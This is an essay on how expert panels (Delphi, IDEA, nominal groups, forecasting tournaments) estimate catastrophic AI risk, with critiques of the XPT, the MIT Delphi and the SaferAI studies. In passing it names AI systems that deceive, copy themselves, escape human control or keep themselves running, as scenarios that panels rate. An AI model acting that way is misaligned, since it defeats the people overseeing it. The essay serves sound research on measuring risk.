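# How Expert Panels Go Wrong When They Estimate Catastrophic AI Risk

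## The methods and their use on catastrophic AI risk

Structured expert elicitation means collecting expert judgments by a fixed, documented procedure, usually to combine them into one ranking or probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, and conservation biologists use it to assess the prospects of threatened species. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes it as a method for cases where data are absent or uninformative but someone still has to make a critical decision.

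Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems, or people using them, do harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. There is no record of AI catastrophes of that size, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Even for smaller harms, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, find few data that anyone can link directly to the use of AI. They make an exception for biological weapons, because the absence of attacks in recent years at least gives an upper bound on the risk. Governments that want to set a limit, and companies that must decide whether to release a model, therefore have reason to ask experts.

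People then quote the experts' answer as a single percentage, from which a reader can learn very little about how the panel arrived at it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction that forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the specialists' answer. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 0.38%, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The specialists' figure was about eight times as high, although both groups took part in the same tournament during the same months.

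### Delphi

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed Delphi in the early Cold War at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the American military. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven people (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The seven answered anonymously, and their first figures ran from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, so the highest answer was little more than twice the lowest instead of a hundred times. Nobody has ever found out whether the new range was right, which makes the first Delphi more like a panel on AI catastrophe than most later experiments were.

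In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) identifies three problems with committees. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, and the studies Dalkey cites found no significant correlation between that influence and competence. Irrelevant and repeated material crowds out useful discussion. The group also presses its members to compromise. To counter these problems, the Delphi method keeps panellists anonymous, lets them hear from one another only through the organisers ("controlled feedback"), and summarises their answers with a statistic instead of seeking an agreed verdict.

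A typical exercise begins with a questionnaire that asks each panellist for numbers, such as the date by which some technology will exist or the probability that it will exist by a given date. The organisers send back the median and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers) and invite everyone to revise. From then on, anyone whose answer lies well away from the median has to give reasons. The organisers circulate a summary of the reasons, collect and circulate counter-arguments, and ask for another revision. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The median of the last round is the group's answer. Because only outliers have to defend their answers, a panellist who is short of time can avoid this work by moving towards the median.

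The purpose of the rounds has been somewhat unclear from the start. Khodyakov (2023) dates the first journal article on the method to 1963. In that article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer sought the most reliable consensus they could get from a group of experts. Four years later, Dalkey wrote that the procedure is not particularly aimed at unanimity and that a spread of opinion in the last round is normal. Both descriptions are still in use. Saeri and colleagues introduce Delphi as a method for building consensus, then credit it with revealing genuine disagreement.

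Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most cases the spread of answers shrinks with every round. On questions whose answers the experimenters could look up, the median moved towards the truth more often than not. For the other questions, Dalkey claimed only that opinions converged.

Dalkey also did not know why the panellists' answers converged. In one experiment, 23 people answered twenty almanac-style questions, saw feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 answered again without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. The control group converged about as much on all but two of the questions, and its answers were just as accurate. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from thinking about the questions a second time. But among the people who received feedback, the middle half of the revised answers stayed within the range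 of the original middle half on all twenty questions, compared with only thirteen in the control group. Dalkey took the difference as a sign of social pressure, of information passing between panellists, or of both.

RAND, which invented Delphi, later published a much harsher assessment of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and thought it might be useful only as an informal aid to thinking.

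The nominal group technique is a structured meeting in which people write down ideas alone, read them out in turn, clarify them, and then vote on or rank them in private. It is better suited to producing a list, such as AI scenarios worth worrying about, than to estimating a probability.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgments about biosecurity. Its developers later tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps in enough detail for someone new to the protocol to run it.

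Panellists begin by investigating the question. They make sure that they understand it, consult any source except one another, and write down a private estimate. If the question is about a quantity, such as the number of attacks in a year, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the bounds. The bounds come first because panellists who start with a best guess anchor on it and set their bounds closer to it. For the probability of a single event, they leave out the percentage, since few people can say how confident they are in a degree of confidence.

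One panellist's bounds may express 60% confidence and another's 90%, so the analyst stretches or shrinks them all to a common level before anyone compares them. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and common level S, the rule is:

lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose a panellist expects 20 attacks and is 60% sure the number will fall between 10 and 40. Rescaling to a common level of 80% widens the bounds to about 7 and 47 and leaves the best guess at 20. The rule is crude, and panellists may correct the result if it misstates what they believe.

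The panel then sees a graph of everyone's estimates under codenames and discusses it in a workshop, on a call or by email. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The discussion is meant to reveal whether panellists have read the question differently or know something the others don't, and they don't have to agree. Afterwards each panellist makes a second private estimate, and the analyst takes the simple average of the lower bounds, the best guesses and the upper bounds separately.

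An example from the guide shows how discussion can improve a panel's estimates. Hemming and colleagues had a panel estimate the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round everyone but one person gave 0.5 or less, and the one much higher answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. A panel estimating the risk of extinction from AI might produce a similar outlier and have a similar discussion, but there would be no known true figure to compare its estimates with.

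IDEA takes the private first answer, the anonymous feedback and the chance to revise from Delphi, which is roughly half a century older. It adds the question about bounds, usually stops after two rounds, and reports a mean, whereas Dalkey preferred the median. The main change is that panellists talk to one another. Dalkey had tried this in the summer of 1967 with ten graduate students, who answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others in a structured discussion that ended in an agreed answer. The questionnaires did slightly better, and he concluded that the median of quick private guesses would have beaten the groups' agreed answers. IDEA's designers kept the discussion but dropped the agreed answer. They cite experiments in which adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi made the answers more accurate. The two findings are compatible, because discussion may well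 help people think and still be a poor way to settle on a number.

### Why an AI catastrophe is hard to put a number on

In the XPT, the specialists put the chance of an extinction caused by AI this century at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. A century without such an extinction would hardly favour either group, because the specialists gave that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. Telling the two estimates apart would take something like a hundred comparable centuries, since the chance of getting through all of them without an extinction is about 5% on the specialists' estimate and 68% on the superforecasters'. Small probabilities are unfamiliar even to professional forecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, said that the forecasting of low probabilities was "very little studied".

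When people cannot judge a forecast, they usually judge the forecaster instead. Hemming and colleagues hold that the best guide to how well people will do is how they did before on closely related tasks, and that age, publications and the esteem of peers are very poor guides. It is unclear, though, which tasks are closely related to forecasting a catastrophe that would be the first of its kind. The superforecasters earned their title on questions with horizons of up to two years. That is a real achievement and some evidence of good habits of mind, but how far their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100 is an open question. The organisers of the XPT included short-run and medium-run questions partly to find out.

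The outcome is also poorly defined. "A catastrophe caused by AI" might mean an engineered epidemic, a collapse of the power grid or the slow entrenchment of a dictatorship, and two panellists who both write 10% may have different events in mind. If so, the average of their answers is not the probability of any clearly defined event. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts on their own panel who rated the same risk may have imagined different routes to the harm, or concentrated on the kind of damage that is easiest to count.

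A useful panellist on AI and bioweapons has to know both what the models can do and what a laboratory needs to grow a virus. Few people know both sides of such questions, and Murray and colleagues give this shortage as their reason for trying language models in place of experts.

Those who do qualify have often already made up their minds. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so the tournament may have partly measured how dangerous they think the world is in general. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of argument. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the result is less likely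 to embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, where forecasts would soon be checked. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit people who sincerely expect little to happen this decade and a catastrophe later in the century.

A panel can still be useful. Dalkey observed in 1967 that a group has at least as much information as any of its members, but also at least as much misinformation, which he thought people usually overlooked when they praised groups over individuals. Observation eventually shows which of a panel's beliefs about starfish are right, but a panel on AI catastrophe has to rely mostly on its procedure to separate information from misinformation.

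### The main panels so far

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the probability of various disasters by 2100 and to answer dozens of shorter-range questions. The median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

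Strictly speaking, the XPT was a tournament with Delphi-like stages. As in a Delphi study, participants forecast repeatedly, saw one another's reasons and could revise their forecasts, and one remembered their teammates as a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". But they argued directly, in teams, instead of communicating through an organiser. Delphi's inventors wanted to remove persuasion from the process as far as they could, whereas the Institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Even with these bonuses, few participants changed their minds.

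The study with the most participants is a true Delphi. Researchers connected with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that organisations carry on as now and once assuming that the world takes practical, cost-effective precautions. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, panellists saw how the others had answered, read their comments and could revise their own answers.

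In the business-as-usual scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. "Dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that develop or are given abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, topped the list of most severe risks, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average estimate, not about the actual risk. With precautions in place, the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

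Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against inferring from these eighteen estimates a high chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, because they did not ask for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. But the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is the sum of their probabilities, whatever the correlation. With eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, that number is at least 2.1 by late 2030 if nothing changes. A single disaster could count as several of these risks, and if the risks are strongly correlated, possibly none would turn catastrophic. Still, five years with no catastrophe and no new precautions would be some evidence against the panel's estimates, though not against most forecasts for 2100.

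Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies, but this caveat is easily lost. The first headline finding on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that "18 of 24 AI risk domains carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", and the site mentions the experts only in the sentence underneath.

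The Delphi's 21.5% and the XPT's 3% are estimates of different events, so the difference between them does not show that experts became far more worried between 2022 and 2025. The XPT figure is for extinction by 2100, and the Delphi figure is for a catastrophe by 2030, which could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. For a closer comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that gave AI catastrophes by 2030 a probability of between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the threshold there was still around 800 million deaths. The Delphi's lower threshold must explain some of the gap. The choice of people may explain some as well, since the Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk and the tournaments relied partly on generalists. Nobody can say how much each contributes without a panel that answers both versions of the question.

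SaferAI, a research organisation that works on measuring AI risk, has tried breaking a scenario into steps instead of asking experts for the probability of the whole disaster. Its researchers establish how likely each step is without AI, then ask experts how much AI raises that likelihood, an increase they call "uplift". This approach is attractive because a security specialist who has no idea how to estimate the probability that civilisation will end may have a view on how often criminals succeed in writing working malware.

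Their pilot study, published in March 2025, dealt with just that step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal group attacking a large American company, and told their panellists that without AI the group would succeed in creating malware 25% of the time. That baseline came from professional forecasters in a separate study. The panellists then looked at five tasks of rising difficulty from Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles for testing AI models. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve everything in Cybench.

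The conditional form of the question is a good idea, because the estimates remain usable when a better model arrives. Readers can look up the estimate for a harder task. But the estimates rest on little data. Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the questions. The panel worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions about whether success at such puzzles means much in a real attack. The study also went through the IDEA steps quickly. For each task, panellists had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Hemming and colleagues recommend about two weeks for the first round alone when panellists work remotely.

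The second SaferAI study, from December 2025, gave its panel far more time. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts worked through a ransomware attack by a mid-level criminal group on a small company. They estimated on their own, met in an online workshop that superforecasters facilitated, and then estimated again on their own. The model behind the questions multiplies four things: the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product, since the attacker has to get through every step:

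P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps magnifies small changes in them. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from about 3% to about 8%. An error of ten points in the same direction at every step would change the estimate by a similar factor.

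The panellists differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly an artefact, as Murray and colleagues say, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no such limit. The human panel estimated only one of the nine attack scenarios behind the study's best-known result, that AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of them. The researchers used a language model to simulate several experts and extend the estimates to the full set, and they advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

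Other researchers have asked similar conditional questions about catastrophic scenarios, and the SaferAI methodology paper describes some of their work. Luca Righetti and a co-author, for example, estimated how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled a further 10% of science undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. That scenario is much closer to what governments fear than ransomware at a small firm is. For ransomware, the SaferAI team could start from police statistics, vendors' reports and case histories, and ask their panel to estimate only the difference that AI makes. An unprecedented attack, or an AI system that escapes human control, has no such baseline, so the experts have to estimate that too.

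## Listing and ranking the scenarios

Whoever chooses the scenarios determines part of the result before any expert gives a number. SaferAI's researchers chose the ransomware attack that their panel estimated, and the MIT Delphi panel rated 24 risks from an existing catalogue. In the nominal group technique, the panel draws up the list itself.

### How a nominal group works

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced the nominal group technique in 1971. The group is "nominal", or a group in name only, because its members sit in one room but do much of the work alone. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) describe the usual steps in a chapter of *Transforming Conservation*. A facilitator asks a question, such as how AI could contribute to a million deaths, and everyone writes down ideas in silence. The members then take turns reading their ideas out (the "round robin"), and the facilitator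 records each one while nobody comments. Next, the group goes through the list to clarify what each entry means. Anyone may explain an idea, so the person who proposed it does not have to defend it. Finally, the members privately vote on the ideas or score them, and the group normally chooses the one with the best result.

The University of Kentucky's version follows a 1975 handbook that Delbecq and Van de Ven co-wrote. The members rank the items silently, see the average ranks and then rank again. The organisers report each item's total votes and how many people voted for it, which lets readers tell an item with a few keen supporters from one that most of the group put somewhere on their lists.

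The discussion before the vote is a weak point. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even very slight negativity can significantly change the final vote. This matters for AI risk because the worst scenarios also tend to sound the most far-fetched, so one sceptical remark might lose a scenario its votes. A facilitator can reduce this effect by allowing only questions about what an idea means until everyone has voted.

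### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments described in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) test a simpler procedure, in which people estimate a number alone, talk, and estimate again. In 1973 Gustafson and colleagues found this procedure more accurate than open discussion or Delphi. In 1981 Fischer found no differences, and in 1982 Boje and Murnighan found none between nominal groups and Delphi.

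Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, which answered ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Eleven groups used each of four methods: open discussion, a nominal group, Delphi, and a prediction market, in which participants trade bets on the answer. Eight specialists consulted beforehand had all expected open discussion to do no better than any of the other three. Overall, the methods did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Delphi beat open discussion on two questions and matched it on eight, while the nominal groups did a little better on some questions and a little worse on others. The nominal groups also improved little on the simple average of what people had thought before they talked. With only eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. But it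 does not support the claim that nominal groups were more accurate than open discussion, for which Wintle and colleagues cite it.

None of this bears directly on listing. In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq did compare the methods on a task that called for ideas, and the members of nominal groups were the most satisfied with the process, but they may still have missed something important. The case for silent writing on a topic like AI catastrophe therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that people who write before they talk cannot all follow the first speaker.

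### Scenarios that nobody proposes

Asking panelists to write down scenarios silently only captures the scenarios that at least one of them thinks of. A panel of virologists and security engineers will probably produce a good list of epidemics and cyberattacks but have little to say about how a dictatorship could gradually entrench itself. A scenario missing from the final list gets no votes and no probability, so the estimate of total risk comes out too low.

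*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, suggests that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on risk, because they can miss scenarios. It also points out that there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have good catalogues of attacks. A lower bound can help someone compare precautions, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know that a system is safe. An estimate from an incomplete list may not even be a lower bound, since a panel that overestimates the risk from every scenario on the list can still overestimate the total.

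SaferAI's procedure shows how many scenarios an organiser may have to leave out. Murray and colleagues crossed types of attacker, target and attack to get 560 combinations. They narrowed these down using the historical record, plausibility and the ways AI might help, and checked their choices with cybersecurity experts. SaferAI went on to model nine scenarios. Filtering by the historical record is sensible for ransomware, but in a study of catastrophes it would remove the unprecedented cases the study is meant to cover. Murray and colleagues deliberately kept some novel elements, which partly addresses this problem.

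Organisers cannot tell from the votes whether a scenario is missing. They could roughly estimate how many are missing by having two groups draw up lists separately. Suppose each group lists 20 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists. The calculation ecologists use to estimate fish stocks from marked and recaptured fish would put the total at 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The two lists contain 30 different scenarios, so by this estimate about ten are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to think of the same famous scenarios.

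The easiest remedy is to collect scenarios from anyone who wants to send them in before the panel meets. Contributors don't need to be good at probabilities, so the organisers can include many people they wouldn't trust with an estimate. A more systematic approach, which Jackson and colleagues credit to Wisakanto and colleagues, is to go through the capabilities, knowledge and access that an AI system might have, and the parts of society it might affect, and ask what each could lead to. This approach depends less on which scenarios people are already discussing. It also produces what Murray and colleagues call a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios, so somebody still has to shorten the list.

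Outside reviewers can then look for missing scenarios. A little evidence suggests that reviewers catch errors. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. But that was one reviewer, and a missing scenario is harder to notice than a false number on the page. Reviewers from fields that the panel lacks seem more likely to help than more people from the panel's own profession.

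The MIT researchers' catalogue draws on 74 earlier frameworks and 1,725 documented risks, a much wider base than any meeting could provide. But it can contain only risks that somebody had already written down, and sorting them into 24 groups hides some of them. "Weapons & cyberattacks", for example, covers both a state's autonomous-weapons programme and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf model. Saeri and colleagues accepted this because a finer list would have been too much work for the panel.

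### What a vote leaves out

Suppose a panel has to rank these two scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI in hospital software | 60% | 1,000 | 600 |
| Epidemic from an AI-designed virus | 0.1% | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the panellists vote for the scenario they think more likely, they unanimously choose the hospital software, although the epidemic has more than 1,600 times as many expected deaths. The ranking would be the same if the epidemic killed a thousand people instead of a billion, so readers can't infer the death toll from the ranks alone.

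Panels may get a figure like 0.1% badly wrong. But even if the true chance of the epidemic were a thousand times lower, at one in a million, it would still have 1,000 expected deaths, compared with 600 for the software. Expected deaths are not the only reasonable basis for a decision, and a health ministry may have good reason to fix the software first, since it knows how to do that. But it should at least have the figures when it decides.

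Replacing votes with scores does not solve the problem if the organisers then add the scores up. Wintle and colleagues ask whether an option with scores of 10, 10 and 2 should beat one with 8, 7 and 7. Both total 22, so the sum doesn't separate them. Adding likelihood to harm makes sense only on logarithmic scales, where each extra point means ten times the chance or ten times the deaths, and few people scoring from 1 to 10 are likely to be thinking in powers of ten. On logarithmic scales, the software gets about −0.2 for likelihood and 3 for deaths, a total of 2.8, while the epidemic gets −3 and 9, a total of 6. The gap of 3.2 points corresponds to the same factor of more than 1,600 as before.

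A milder form of this problem affects the MIT severity ranking. Saeri and colleagues number the five levels of harm from 1 to 5 and rank the risks by average severity. A risk certain to cause "severe" harm, say 10,000 deaths, would score 4. A risk with equal chances of "minor" harm and a catastrophe that kills at least a million people would score only 3.5, despite at least 500,000 expected deaths. In the actual results, "competitive dynamics" (companies or states racing one another) tied with "dangerous capabilities" at 3.49, though the panel gave the first a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and the second 21.5%. Those percentages are a better guide for readers who care mainly about catastrophe, although they don't distinguish a million deaths from human extinction.

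Saeri and colleagues also showed every panellist all 24 risks and asked them to pick up to three that most concerned them over the next five years, in no particular order. They preferred this to a full ranking partly because their pilot testers found it artificial to rank more than the top few. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5% on average, so the top risk got only about twice the share expected by chance.

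Both of those risks were also near the top by severity. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people trusting AI systems too much or becoming dependent on them, came eighth in the vote but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that panellists rated severity only for risks they knew about but could vote for any risk, so the vote may reflect what is prominent to people outside the field. The second is that panellists may have cared about something the severity scale does not fully capture. This seems plausible here, since the scale has columns for harms such as deaths, lost money and lost privacy, but none for loneliness or emotional dependence. A simpler possibility is that some people voted for what they thought most likely. The study's data are public, so a first step towards testing these explanations would be to compare the votes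 of people who rated overreliance with the votes of those who did not.

It is better to ask panellists separately how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do, and to publish both answers. A vote is still a quick way to cut a list of sixty scenarios to twenty. If the organisers use one, they should let any panellist restore a scenario that would be extremely harmful, however few votes it received.

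### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Saeri and colleagues say in their supplement that the 24 categories were designed to be mutually exclusive. But they concede in a footnote to the main text that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

The items overlap largely because the list mixes causes with outcomes. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, the regulator has no power to stop it, and a terrorist uses the model to make a virus. The resulting epidemic could fall under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves. On that view, the top item in the MIT severity ranking differs in kind from some of the items below it.

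Overlapping scenarios can split the vote. Suppose a panel has 30 members with one vote each, and 16 of them fear an engineered epidemic most. If eight of those 16 vote for "bioweapons" and eight for "dangerous capabilities", a third item with ten votes wins.

With probabilities the danger is that readers add up or combine figures that refer to the same event. Take 18 risks that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they always occur together, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is

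1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Real risks probably lie somewhere in between, and the chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on where. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments and companies handle AI badly. If they do, each risk has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if they don't, none does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 20%. Suppose instead that each risk has a 30% chance if they handle AI badly and a 5% chance if they don't. Each risk again has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 68%.

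Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess this joint probability, so their results cannot show which of these pictures is closest to what the panel believes. The results do imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the chance of the most likely one, which the panel put at 21.5% on average.

Laying the scenarios out as causal chains removes much of the double counting. Racing between companies is then treated as raising the chance of a later step, and only the harm at the end counts as an outcome. Murray and colleagues, who model attacks this way, break a step down further only where that helps an expert answer. They acknowledge that a detailed chain leaves out routes an expert might have allowed for in a single overall judgment, and that if each expert imagines a different mechanism, the combined answer may not describe any coherent scenario. Errors in the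 steps also multiply when the estimates are combined.

It is simpler to get the total by asking the panel directly for the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe of this size by this date, by any route, listed or not. The XPT did something similar when it asked for the chance of human extinction from any cause as well as from AI. The answer is still a judgment, and panellists may find it harder to give than an estimate for one concrete scenario. But the organisers don't have to assume anything about how the risks are correlated, and they can use the answer to check the list. If a panellist gives three scenarios 3%, 2% and 1% but puts the total at 10%, at least four percentage points must come from something the list leaves out, and the organisers can ask what it is.

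## Choosing the panel

Once the organisers have a list of scenarios, they must decide whom to ask about it. On AI catastrophe, that choice may matter more than anything they do afterwards. In the XPT, months of argument did little to close the gap between specialists and superforecasters. Individuals differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both are computer scientists with long publication records, so both would qualify for a panel chosen by credentials.

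### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has experienced a catastrophe caused by AI, so organisers have to pick people with related expertise. They usually choose from AI researchers, AI risk specialists, specialists in the field where the harm would occur (such as biology or cybersecurity), and superforecasters.

AI researchers know how the systems work and have watched them improve. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. Many AI researchers also haven't studied the arguments about catastrophe. Of the AI professionals who answered Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with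 quite different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. This idea is central to the case that people could lose control of AI.

Risk specialists know the arguments for catastrophic AI risk, but many of them presumably chose their work because those arguments had already convinced them. Domain specialists may never have considered the arguments, but they can still judge the individual attack steps that SaferAI asks about.

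Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, but not on catastrophic AI risk. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists for the MIT Delphi because they thought generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They admit that their panel's probabilities may be less well calibrated as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on short-range forecasts, so those results don't settle which group to prefer. Domain specialists have the best claim to a place on a panel that estimates a single step of an attack, but no group has a strong enough claim to justify leaving out the others when the panel estimates the probability of the whole catastrophe.

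The written entry criteria also matter. Saeri and colleagues define experts as people with knowledge, professional experience or research contributions related to harms from AI. To qualify, a panellist needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. Jobs at AI research labs counted, but university posts counted only if they had a governance or risk focus. A professor who considered the arguments about AI risk, found them weak and went back to computer vision would not qualify, while a colleague who found them convincing and wrote three papers about them would. The criteria are sensible for finding informed people, but they also select partly for opinion.

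### From invitation to answer

The people who estimate a risk are a small and unusual subset of those who meet the definition of an expert. Some experts are never invited, most of those invited don't accept, and panellists may skip questions they feel unqualified to answer.

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists through four channels. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues (snowball sampling). They also put up a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. Snowball sampling helps organisers find qualified people they have never heard of. But people tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do, so if the first panellists are unusually worried, the later ones probably will be too.

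The XPT's organisers advertised on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. According to a passage of the tournament's report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Another reader quotes the report's caveat that those who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields.

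Figures in the same discussion suggest that the presence of effective altruists does not fully explain the specialists' high estimate of AI risk. The domain experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The ratio of 7.4 is almost as large as the ratio of about eight for AI, yet effective altruists are not known for high estimates of nuclear extinction. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war over roughly the same period at 0.1%. So specialists may give higher probabilities than superforecasters to rare disasters in general, whatever movement they belong to. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the nuclear experts may have included fewer effective altruists than the AI experts did.

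Response rates are low even when the organisers choose whom to invite.

| Study | Approached | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, email invitations and nominations only | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware panel | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Field, survey of AI professionals | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

Saeri and colleagues could track responses in only two of their four channels. The other 109 panellists (40%) presumably came through the two untracked channels, the public form and the professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those appeals and ignored them. A self-nominated panellist may be as knowledgeable as an invited one, but has shown more eagerness to give an opinion on AI risk.

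SaferAI approached cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had taken part in similar studies. The full set of questions for the ransomware attack required 50 estimates per person in each round, each with a range and a rationale, although the organisers cut some to save time. The work could take weeks or months, so only people with much spare time or a strong interest in the subject are likely to agree to it. Murray and colleagues rightly call their nine panellists a convenience sample, and with so few, one unusual person has a ninth of the weight in any average.

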